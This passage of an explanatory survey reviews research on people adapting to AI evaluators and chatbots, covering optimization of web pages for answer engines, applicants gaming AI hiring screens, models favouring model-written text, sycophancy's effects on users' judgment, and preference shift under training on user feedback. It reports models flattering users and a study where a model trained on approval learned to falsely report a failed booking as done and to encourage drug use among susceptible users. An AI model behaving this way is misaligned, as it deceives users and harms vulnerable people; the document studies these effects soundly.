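*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar edits on product recommendations and on questions about news, debates and general topics, measuring how much earlier the model cited a page after the edit. Only 3 of 54 combinations of edit and subject gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics moved pages down by about half a place on general questions and 0.8 places on debates.

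The order in which the model received the pages mattered much more than the edits. For retail products, the best edit, adding a summary at the top of the page, moved a product up by 0.36 places on average. Putting the unedited page first in the model's input moved it up by 2.77 places.

Puerto and colleagues say their results differ from the 2023 results because the studies used different measures, and a page can fill more of an answer without being cited earlier. That may be only part of the explanation, since the 2023 study found equally large gains when it gave early sentences more weight. The two studies also used different models.

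The gains shrank further as more pages adopted the same edit. This is unavoidable when pages compete for rank, because one page can move up only if another moves down. If ten competing pages all improve their text equally, their owners have done extra work without moving up, though readers still benefit if the pages really are better.

Chen and Koudas studied which pages commercial engines cite when nobody has intervened. Over 90 days, they collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about home internet and a small market for business software. Consultants often advise adding a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ) to a page. In the home internet data, pages with FAQ blocks had 18% more citations than pages without them. But among pages on the same website, those with FAQ blocks had 3% fewer citations, a difference that could easily be chance. The blocks were more common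 on websites that were cited more often, appearing on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of sites and 23% in the least-cited quarter.

Pages got more citations if their title or one of their paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked. An increase of one standard deviation in either kind of match was associated with about 15% more citations. Readers also benefit when a page answers their question directly.

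Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. How often ChatGPT's own search retrieved a page and how high it ranked the page explained 32%. This helps locate where the selection happens, but it doesn't show publishers how to get their pages retrieved, because the researchers couldn't observe most of what determines the ranking.

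Some of a company's visibility doesn't depend on its pages. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand the user hadn't mentioned, the brand didn't appear on any of the pages ChatGPT cited. An experiment assigned brand names to product profiles at random, and the same profile reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. These experiments used small, cheap models, and larger ones may behave differently.

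### Rewriting six identical products

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested optimization on public web pages. They invented 80 brands and gave each one six products with the same specifications and almost the same price. One product had a plain description and plain customer reviews. The researchers rewrote the text for each of the other five using a different optimization method. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the links and asked them to rank the six products.

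A method called CORE repeatedly revises a text based on how models rank it. The text it produced ranked first for 66–76% of brands, depending on the engine, compared with the 17% expected by chance. The products were identical, so CORE improved only their scores.

A real seller would probably gain less. The engines received the links directly, so the pages didn't have to compete to be found. The researchers had also tuned CORE's texts partly on ChatGPT's rankings, although the texts did well on Gemini and Grok too. And the methods rewrote the customer reviews, which an honest seller can't do. Reversing the order of the links also raised CORE's success rate on ChatGPT from 74% to 94%.

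Texts that rank well with one model can also rank poorly with another. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same descriptions and reviews as plain text, it usually put CORE's version last and most often put the plain version first.

The study also checked whether the numbers in the rewritten descriptions matched the product specifications. An automatic checker flagged all 80 descriptions given the "add statistics" edit and only 6 of the other 320. Its results matched those of human reviewers on all 50 descriptions they examined. The model had few statistics about the products, so when told to add some, it made some up.

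### How publishers and Google responded

Many news publishers responded to generative AI by blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt, a file where websites list the crawlers they don't want. Zhao and Berman (2025) report in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that about 75% of top publishers did this from mid-2023 onward. Within six weeks of blocking, their weekly visits fell by about 7% compared with publishers that hadn't blocked. Less precise data on home browsing showed a similar drop, so the loss may include human readers as well as bots. However, publishers chose when to block, and something else may have affected their traffic at the same time. Some stopped blocking the crawlers in 2024.

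Compared with retail websites, publishers' pages gained 68% more interactive elements and 50% more advertising and targeting components. Publishers didn't start producing more text. Zhao and Berman suggest that publishers are investing in formats that models can't easily copy. The growth in advertising could equally mean that publishers are trying to earn more from each remaining visitor.

Answer engines can also reduce the reward for writing a page. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French and found that Google's AI Overviews cut search traffic to the English versions by about 5%. Wikipedia's contributors wrote less when they lost some of their readers to China's block, so they might do so again, though a 5% loss may be too small for them to notice.

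In May, Google (2026) published a guide to AI search that recommends original content and disputes several popular optimization tips. Search Engine Journal reports that Google describes optimizing for AI search as "still SEO" because its AI features use the same core ranking systems as ordinary search. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the guide also tells site owners not to focus too much on structured data (labels that describe a page's content to machines) or seek inauthentic mentions.

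The advice on structured data fits what Chen and Koudas found. But they also found that 93% of the pages Gemini cited were missing from Google's top 50 results, even for queries Gemini wrote itself. Google's guide covers the AI features in its search engine, while the study used Gemini through an API, so both may be right. Ranking high in ordinary search doesn't guarantee a citation in every Google product.

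Researchers have shown that text planted in a page or document can sway the model reading it without improving anything for human readers. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why enforcement is difficult. By early December, Google had updated its guidance on AI search with tips that *Google Updates Guidance On AI SEO With More Actionable Advice* (Montti, 2026) describes as more practical.

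### Seeming analytical to an AI recruiter

Job applicants usually know less about an AI evaluator than website owners know about a search engine, so they guess what will score well. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. Those who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, which the researchers call the AI assessment effect.

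In one experiment, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a person to, and 5.85 when they expected an AI to. Expecting an AI raised the average more than twice as much as expecting a person did.

Another experiment offered a real reward, a place in a paid pool of research participants. Applicants ranked four analytical and four intuitive traits by how well each trait described them. The ranks of the analytical traits add up to 10 if all four come first and 26 if all four come last, so 18 is neutral and a lower total means a more analytical self-description. The median total was 18 for applicants who expected a person to judge them and 16 for those who expected an algorithm.

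A pilot study on the freelancing site Upwork also provides some evidence from outside experiments. The 278 applicants for an event-planning job rated themselves from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical). Those told in the advertisement that an AI would assess them averaged 4.41, while those told that a person would averaged 4.02. The researchers couldn't fully randomize who saw which advertisement, and the question explicitly told applicants to convince the assessor.

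Participants were adapting strategically to a rule they had guessed. They had no earlier rewards from the AI to learn from, but they believed it would value analysis over intuition. When the researchers asked some of them to write about why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect disappeared and even slightly reversed.

The change can affect who gets the job. If an employer accepted only people who rated themselves above 6, 27% of participants would pass with an AI assessor but not with a human one. That figure overstates the effect, because people's answers vary from day to day, and some would move above 6 even with the same assessor. The candidates are no more analytical than before, and if the AI values empathy, they have hurt their own chances.

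Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City require some employers to disclose that they use AI, but the disclosure itself causes applicants to change their behavior. In a Harvard Business Review article, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) advise employers to explain what the AI evaluates, check regularly whether applicants are becoming more alike, and combine AI with human judgment. Explaining the criteria would correct applicants' mistaken guesses, but it would also give them a more accurate rule to game. When participants learned that an AI would screen them and a person would make the final decision, the change in behavior was smaller but still present.

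### Models that prefer model-written applications

Letting a model write the application may help applicants more than seeming analytical. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common and had several models write their own versions. When the models then compared versions of the same résumé, most strongly preferred their own to the human one. After controlling for text quality, the bias in the major models was 67–82%, where zero would mean no bias.

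In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's AI model were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote theirs themselves. For an applicant with a 10% chance with a self-written résumé, using the employer's model would raise that chance to 12–16%. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

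Self-preference was less consistent when models compared their own résumés with those written by other models. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own résumés over those by Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference among models. A newer audit, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), paired 11 writing models with 9 evaluators and found that some models' cover letters did better regardless of the candidate's qualifications. The size of this bias varied considerably between evaluators.

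Models might prefer model-written text because it is better written. To check this, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had both models and people choose between items described by a person and by GPT-4, without telling them who had written which:

| Item described | Models chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
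| Films | 70% | 58% |

People also preferred GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. For products, though, people and models disagreed sharply. The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, so they are a rough baseline.

All this rewards applicants for using a model, ideally the one the employer uses. The advantage in the simulations came from the wording, since the applicants had the same qualifications, though a clearer résumé can also help an employer see what someone has done. If every applicant used the same model, the advantage would vanish, because employers would still have the same number of interview slots. Applicants who couldn't or wouldn't pay for a good model would be at a disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to the best models a "gate tax", because people would have to pay it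 to avoid discrimination. These studies tested models' choices and didn't follow real applicants, so they show the incentive but not how many people act on it.

Employers can reduce the advantage applicants get from using AI to write their résumés. Xu and colleagues told the evaluating model to ignore where a résumé came from, or had it vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognizing their own text. These measures reduced the bias against human-written résumés by 17–63%.

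### Peer review and grading

Scientific authors increasingly write for models too, whether they know it or not. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram Labs that models wrote about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. More than half of researchers use AI in peer review, often against guidance, according to a Nature report cited in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026).

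It is less clear how authors have responded. In the comparison of abstracts described above, models recommended the paper with GPT-4's abstract more often than people did, so an author who expects an AI reviewer has a reason to let a model write the abstract. This doesn't change the research, and at best it makes the description clearer. However, the models in that experiment were choosing papers for a literature review, and the abstract may have less influence on a reviewer that reads the whole paper.

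Journals and conferences have reacted in opposite ways. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) lists an accounting journal that forbids reviewers to use generative AI even to polish a finished report. The artificial intelligence association AAAI launched its own AI review system in 2025, and the NeurIPS conference organized an experiment with AI-assisted reviewing in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) covers a randomized experiment that the ICML conference ran the same year. It cites a paper arguing that rules allowing reviewers to use AI only for polishing can't currently be enforced. All these measures concern how reviewers use AI, so they don't directly stop authors from writing to please a model.

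Universities are also considering using AI to grade assignments and select applicants, but there is less evidence on how students respond. The closest evidence is a study by Goergen and colleagues, which asked 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college. Those who expected an AI to assess them said they would approach a task more analytically and rely less on intuition. A student who did the same in an essay might reason more carefully, or might only leave out the parts that seem too personal for a machine.

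Students may also face contradictory incentives if a university both screens essays with an AI detector and has a model grade them. The detector gives students a reason to avoid sounding like a chatbot, but sounding like one could raise their grades if the grading model favors model-written text, as the résumé evaluators did.

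## How chatbots' agreement changes judgment and argument, 2024 to 2026

Job applicants have to guess an AI evaluator's criteria, but people who ask a chatbot for advice get approval or correction directly. The reply can change their opinion or make them more confident in the one they already hold. It could also start a habit, such as apologizing less often, that continues when they aren't using the chatbot. Researchers have tested the first two effects far more than the third.

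### Learning a model's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced how a small bias passed from people to an AI model and then to other people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

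The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups, although the same model trained on correct answers had almost no bias. The bias grew because people's answers were inconsistent. If answers were random except that 53% of them were "more sad", a model could match the most answers by always answering "more sad". When the researchers trained the model on such random answers, it answered "more sad" for every group.

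Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they answered, saw the model's answer, and could change their own. Their first answers became more biased, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying.

Other groups saw answers from people, or were misled about where the answers came from:

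| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad", first to last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 51% to 61% | 33% |
| Model | Person | 51% to 55% | 17% |
| People | Model | 49% to 55% | 32% |
| People | Person | No significant change | 11% |

People changed their answers much more often when they thought an AI disagreed with them than when they thought a person did, regardless of which had actually answered. About 55% of the human partners' answers were "more sad". The model's answers were more biased than that, so people working with it had more bias to learn.

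In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates shifted upward by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The researchers measured equally strong effects from the two algorithms, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

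Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect in an experiment with 100 people using pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, people picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, compared with 32% before. The researchers did not establish how long these changes last.

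### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot's answer often depends on the user's view, whereas the face-judging model gave the same answer whatever the participant thought. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models and tested its effects on people. *Science* published the study, with an additional experiment, in March 2026.

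In response to general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done 39% of the time. The models did so about 87% of the time on average, 48 points more, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The models also endorsed 51% of posters on a Reddit forum whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and 47% of actions such as lying or forging a signature. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) says the models endorsed users "49% more often" than people did, but this is evidently a difference in percentage points, because the models' rate on general advice was more than twice the human rate.

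These rates include only replies that clearly took a side, which for the typical model were 885 of the 3,027 replies to the general requests. The pattern held when Cheng and colleagues counted the unclear replies in other ways. They also chose the Reddit posts because people had condemned the poster, so every reply that disagreed with the forum counted as sycophancy.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the user's conduct as justified for some participants and unjustified for others. Those with the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

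The differences were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points, when people read about an invented conflict and saw a single reply. The Decoder also reports that 75% of participants who got a critical reply apologized or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with 50% of those who got an agreeable one.

In the live experiment, participants trusted the agreeable version 8–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were equally likely to describe the agreeable and critical versions as objective. Yet people can recognize sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. Perhaps people notice that a chatbot agrees with them but take this as a sign that they are right.

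### Agreement compared with a neutral reply

The live experiment compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one, so it doesn't show how much the agreement itself changed people's judgment. When asked how much they were in the right, people with the agreeable version gave an average rating of about 5.2, and people with the critical version about 4.2. If they would have answered 5.2 without any chatbot, the criticism caused the whole difference.

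*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one. Because models tend to be sycophantic even without instructions, a second step removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeable chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. In a separate three-week study, users of the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

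Much of the effect in the Science study may therefore have come from the critical chatbot. The evidence for this is indirect, because blaming someone less is different from being willing to apologize. Repeating the original experiment with a neutral chatbot would settle the question.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much money to send to a stranger or how to invest savings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after a short chat with an ordinary one, or after a chat with one that the researchers had told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

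The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it moved users' choices away from their leanings. The gap in choices between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. If someone has three reasons to send the money, for example, the chatbot might repeat all three and add two reasons not to. Most of its arguments support the user, but the only new ones are objections. Sycophancy did matter, since the more agreeable version had a weaker moderating effect, but even that version didn't push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

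This result may not carry over to personal quarrels. A chatbot can supply facts the user has missed about an investment, but it usually has only the user's account of a quarrel, so it can't provide the other person's side.

### Changing an opinion and becoming more certain of it

Several studies show that talking with a model can change people's opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people's views changed after voice conversations with a model, even when the researchers hadn't told it to be persuasive. Views in a comparison group barely changed.

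*DeliberationBench* (2026) compared how people's opinions changed after 4,088 chatbot conversations and after deliberative polls, events where citizens learn about an issue and discuss it. The two sets of changes were related. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but there was no evidence that the conversations did.

A chatbot can also make someone more confident without giving them any evidence. Suppose a person is looking for a hidden rule about numbers and thinks it equally likely that the rule allows only even numbers or that it allows any number. They tell a chatbot they suspect the first rule, and it gives five even numbers as examples. If these were random examples of what the rule allows, each would be twice as likely under the first rule as under the second. After five, the odds in favor of the first rule would be 2⁵ = 32 to 1, so the person would be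 about 97% confident.

Suppose a user guesses that a rule is "even numbers". A chatbot that picks examples to fit that guess will give five even numbers whether or not the guess is right, so the examples are no evidence for it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this argument mathematically and tests it with people trying to find a rule. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess. Random examples showed people numbers that fit the true rule but not their guess.

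Confidence also rose in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, by 0.14 standard deviations on problems with a correct answer. Accuracy on those problems rose by 0.12, so people had some reason to feel more confident. Confidence rose almost as much on questions of taste or values, where nobody can check whether decisions improved.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that chatbots weaken people's judgment. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand moral judgments to the AI, or let it make important personal decisions.

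The most common severe risk was false belief, which was a severe risk in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At least one moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The risk of false belief arose most often because Claude agreed with something the user already believed. In some conversations, it agreed with users who suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them.

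In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. In another 0.018%, or about 270, they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are too low, since many users never return to say what happened. But a transcript can't show what someone would have believed or done without the chatbot.

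The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted moral judgments that weren't their own. Users can give a low rating when they notice a harm, but someone who has come to believe something false may be grateful for the conversation. Companies that train models on such ratings could therefore reward the behavior.

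Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift toward personal topics doesn't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. A change in which conversations people rate could still explain it. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about them, which would raise the share of personal conversations in the sample. People may also have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their problems. The study didn't follow individual users, so it can't separate these explanations from a real change in behavior.

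### Talking with other people afterward

The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to testing for a lasting effect. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship.

By the end, users of the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as they were friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility (willingness to accept that they might be wrong) was no different.

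The difference in satisfaction is small and based on participants' reports rather than on how they treated their friends. The study also ended when participants stopped using the chatbots, so it can't show whether the effect lasts. Lasting effects are possible. The ultimatum game players described earlier, who refused unfair offers in order to teach an AI fairness, kept refusing them when no AI was involved.

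*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) looked at how people talked with each other after using a chatbot. Those whose chatbot had supported their views expressed more agreement with their human partners than other participants did. Chatbots that opposed people's views changed their opinions more, but people trusted them less. A chatbot that agrees with people therefore doesn't necessarily make them more argumentative, at least in their next conversation.

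A chatbot can also improve a discussion while taking part in it. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups with a bot made 16.2 different arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without one. A second study found a smaller effect, and only when the bot acted as a moderator. The bot still helped when the researchers labeled it as an AI.

The Twitter prompt described earlier is better evidence about civility. It led users to send fewer offensive replies, which suggests that a well-timed correction from a machine can make people more polite, though the prompt came from a classifier rather than a chatbot.

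### How current models score

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment. In its first reply, that chatbot tended to agree with the user in 26 of the 30 decisions and to disagree in one. Newer models were not clearly more or less sycophantic than older ones. The comparison dates from the first half of 2026 and doesn't cover later models.

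A model's score also depends on the test. In the 2025 tests by Cheng and colleagues, Google's Gemini sided with only 18% of the Reddit posters whom other users had condemned, while DeepSeek's model sided with 76% and Qwen's with 79%. But on general advice, all 11 models, including Gemini, endorsed users about 77% of the time or more.

Companies have some reason to keep models agreeable. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-agreeable chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people like about as much agreement as current models give.

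Too much agreement can also drive users away. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after complaints that it flattered users. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback. A change in prompt may sometimes reduce sycophancy without retraining. According to Stanford, Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

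## Which version of a changing user a model should serve

A chatbot that agrees with people can make them more certain of their views, and some of them then give the conversation a thumbs up. A company that trains its next model on those ratings is following the preferences of people its last model influenced. Collecting the ratings can also change how people behave if they know a model will learn from them.

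Developers usually treat a user's preferences as fixed, something they can measure first and serve afterward. That assumption fails when the system itself changes what the user wants, which is called an induced preference shift. The developer then has to choose between serving what the user wanted before and what the user wants now.

### People who know they are training an AI

The ultimatum game experiments from Washington University, mentioned earlier, show how measurement can change people's behavior. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, analyzed the choices of 213 people who each played 24 rounds. In each round, a partner proposed a split of $10 that gave the participant between $1 and $6. About half the participants knew that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often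 than the other participants did, but not offers of $4 or more. In a second experiment, participants did the same when only other people would face the AI they trained.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments and a return session. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, participants came back two or three days later and played as they had before, although the researchers had told them they were no longer training an AI. The first session had lasted only about five minutes.

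Participants in the 2023 experiment gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. People might be less willing to teach an AI fairness if it cost them more.

The participants' motive is also unclear. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Wouter Kool says they may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the future. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by having some people train an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting low offers would have earned these participants money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They still rejected unfair offers, which suggests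 they acted more on intuition than on calculation.

A developer who trained a model on the first session would overestimate how often these people reject unfair offers when no AI is learning from them. Testing the same people again two days later wouldn't reveal the error, because they would still be rejecting unfair offers more often. The developer would need a comparison group that had never trained an AI.

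Even then, it isn't obvious which behavior the model should learn. People may want an AI to be fairer than they usually are. But Lauren Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that people training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual, and that the resulting car could be dangerous in a city where other drivers often run yellow lights.

### Standards that change during grading

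People who evaluate a model's answers can change their standards as they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals build automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they often discovered them only by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift.

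Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake. Others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. One of them also said twice that they had given a bad grade only to be consistent with their earlier grades.

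A grader who adds a criterion may have discovered what they wanted all along, but relaxing the proper noun rule looks more like adjusting to what the model can do. If a developer uses the later grades, the model may score better partly because its graders have become more lenient.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle people's criteria, because the criteria depend on the answers people happen to see. They compare this to teachers revising a grading rubric as they read more assignments. But participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show whether their criteria would settle over weeks of use.

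One response is to keep a fixed point of comparison. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses ratings of control ideas to separate improvements in AI-generated ideas from changes in the raters' standards. For example, if the average rating rises by 0.8 points for AI ideas and by 0.5 points for control ideas, only 0.3 points count as improvement.

The tool in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) instead lets users' standards develop. It turns each failure a user finds into a new test case and asks the user to explain what was wrong. In a study, 16 participants wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets with it than with a simpler tool. The tool helps people express their current standards, but it doesn't show whether an earlier standard was better.

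### Learning to win approval

In the studies above, nobody had trained the AI to change people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a model directly on users' approval. They used small open models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users and rate the conversations. They then trained each model on its ratings and repeated the process several times.

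In one task, users asked the model to make a booking, but the booking tool failed and the users didn't see the failure. They tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, some users approved when the model encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use, while others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from background information and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

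The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference in the advice task, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no change in the model that targeted 2% of users.

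These results are two years old and come from models far weaker than today's. The researchers also designed some of the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows how training can teach a model to exploit such people but doesn't measure how common they are.

Evidence has since come from real users. The flattering GPT-4o update and the ratings of Claude conversations, both described earlier, suggest that users' approval can reward a model for the wrong behavior. Neither case shows a deployed model singling out susceptible users.

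The user with the fake booking still wants a table and would be angry to learn that they don't have one, so better information would correct their rating. Information doesn't help in the same way when a person knows what the system did, has changed because of it, and now approves.

### A decision process with a changing user

A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical description of a system that acts repeatedly. The system takes an action a in a state s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

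Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change with the user. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible states of the user's mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
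- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a user in state θ gives to that step.

(In performative prediction, θ stood for a model's settings. Here it stands for the user's state of mind.)

The same step can now get different scores depending on which version of the user judges it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the user could come to have.

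Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories that would make him a believer. Before he becomes one, Bob doesn't want to be shown the theories, even if he later comes to believe them. Once he is a believer, he wants to be shown them always. The two versions of Bob disagree about every choice the system makes, and knowing both sets of preferences perfectly doesn't settle which one it should follow.

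### Which rule picks which policy

Suppose a system can follow either of two policies. The first changes the user's preferences over four weeks, and scores 2 points a week by the old preferences and 9 by the new ones. The second, neutral policy scores 5 points a week by either set of preferences. Under it, the user keeps the old preferences and does as well as they would with no system at all.

| Rule | Neutral policy | Policy that changes the user | Choice |
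|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 5 | 2 | Neutral |
| Current preferences, over 6 weeks | 5 | 4.3 | Neutral |
| Current preferences, over 12 weeks | 5 | 6.7 | Changes the user |
| Final preferences | 5 | 9 | Changes the user |
| Current preferences, looking one week ahead | 5 | 2 | Neutral |
| Current preferences, with influence forbidden | 5 | Not allowed | Neutral |
| No version of the user worse off than without the system | 5 and 5 | 2 and 9, so not allowed | Neutral |

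The rule based on current preferences scores each week by what the user wants in that week. Over 12 weeks, the policy that changes the user gets 2 points in each of four weeks and 9 in each of the other eight, for an average of (8 + 72) / 12 ≈ 6.7. The two policies tie over seven weeks, and the policy that changes the user scores higher over any longer period.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of preferences and a permanent change from one to the other. If the user's long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average possible without it, a system that maximizes current preferences will change the user whenever it plans far enough ahead.

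The rule based on final preferences scores every week at 9, even the first four, because the changed user looks back on them with approval despite having disliked them at the time.

Some of these choices also depend on the scale each version uses for its scores. Suppose the new version uses bigger numbers, and its scores must be halved to match the old version's scale. The policy that changes the user would then score 4.5 by the new preferences, so the rule based on final preferences would choose the neutral policy, which scores 5. We can't infer the right scale from a person's choices, because halving all of one version's scores doesn't change which options it prefers. The rule based on initial preferences avoids this problem because it uses only one version's scores.

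The numbers also don't show whether the change is good. They could describe Bob becoming a conspiracy theorist, or a tutor getting a bored student to love mathematics. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, where the influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same.

### How each rule can fail

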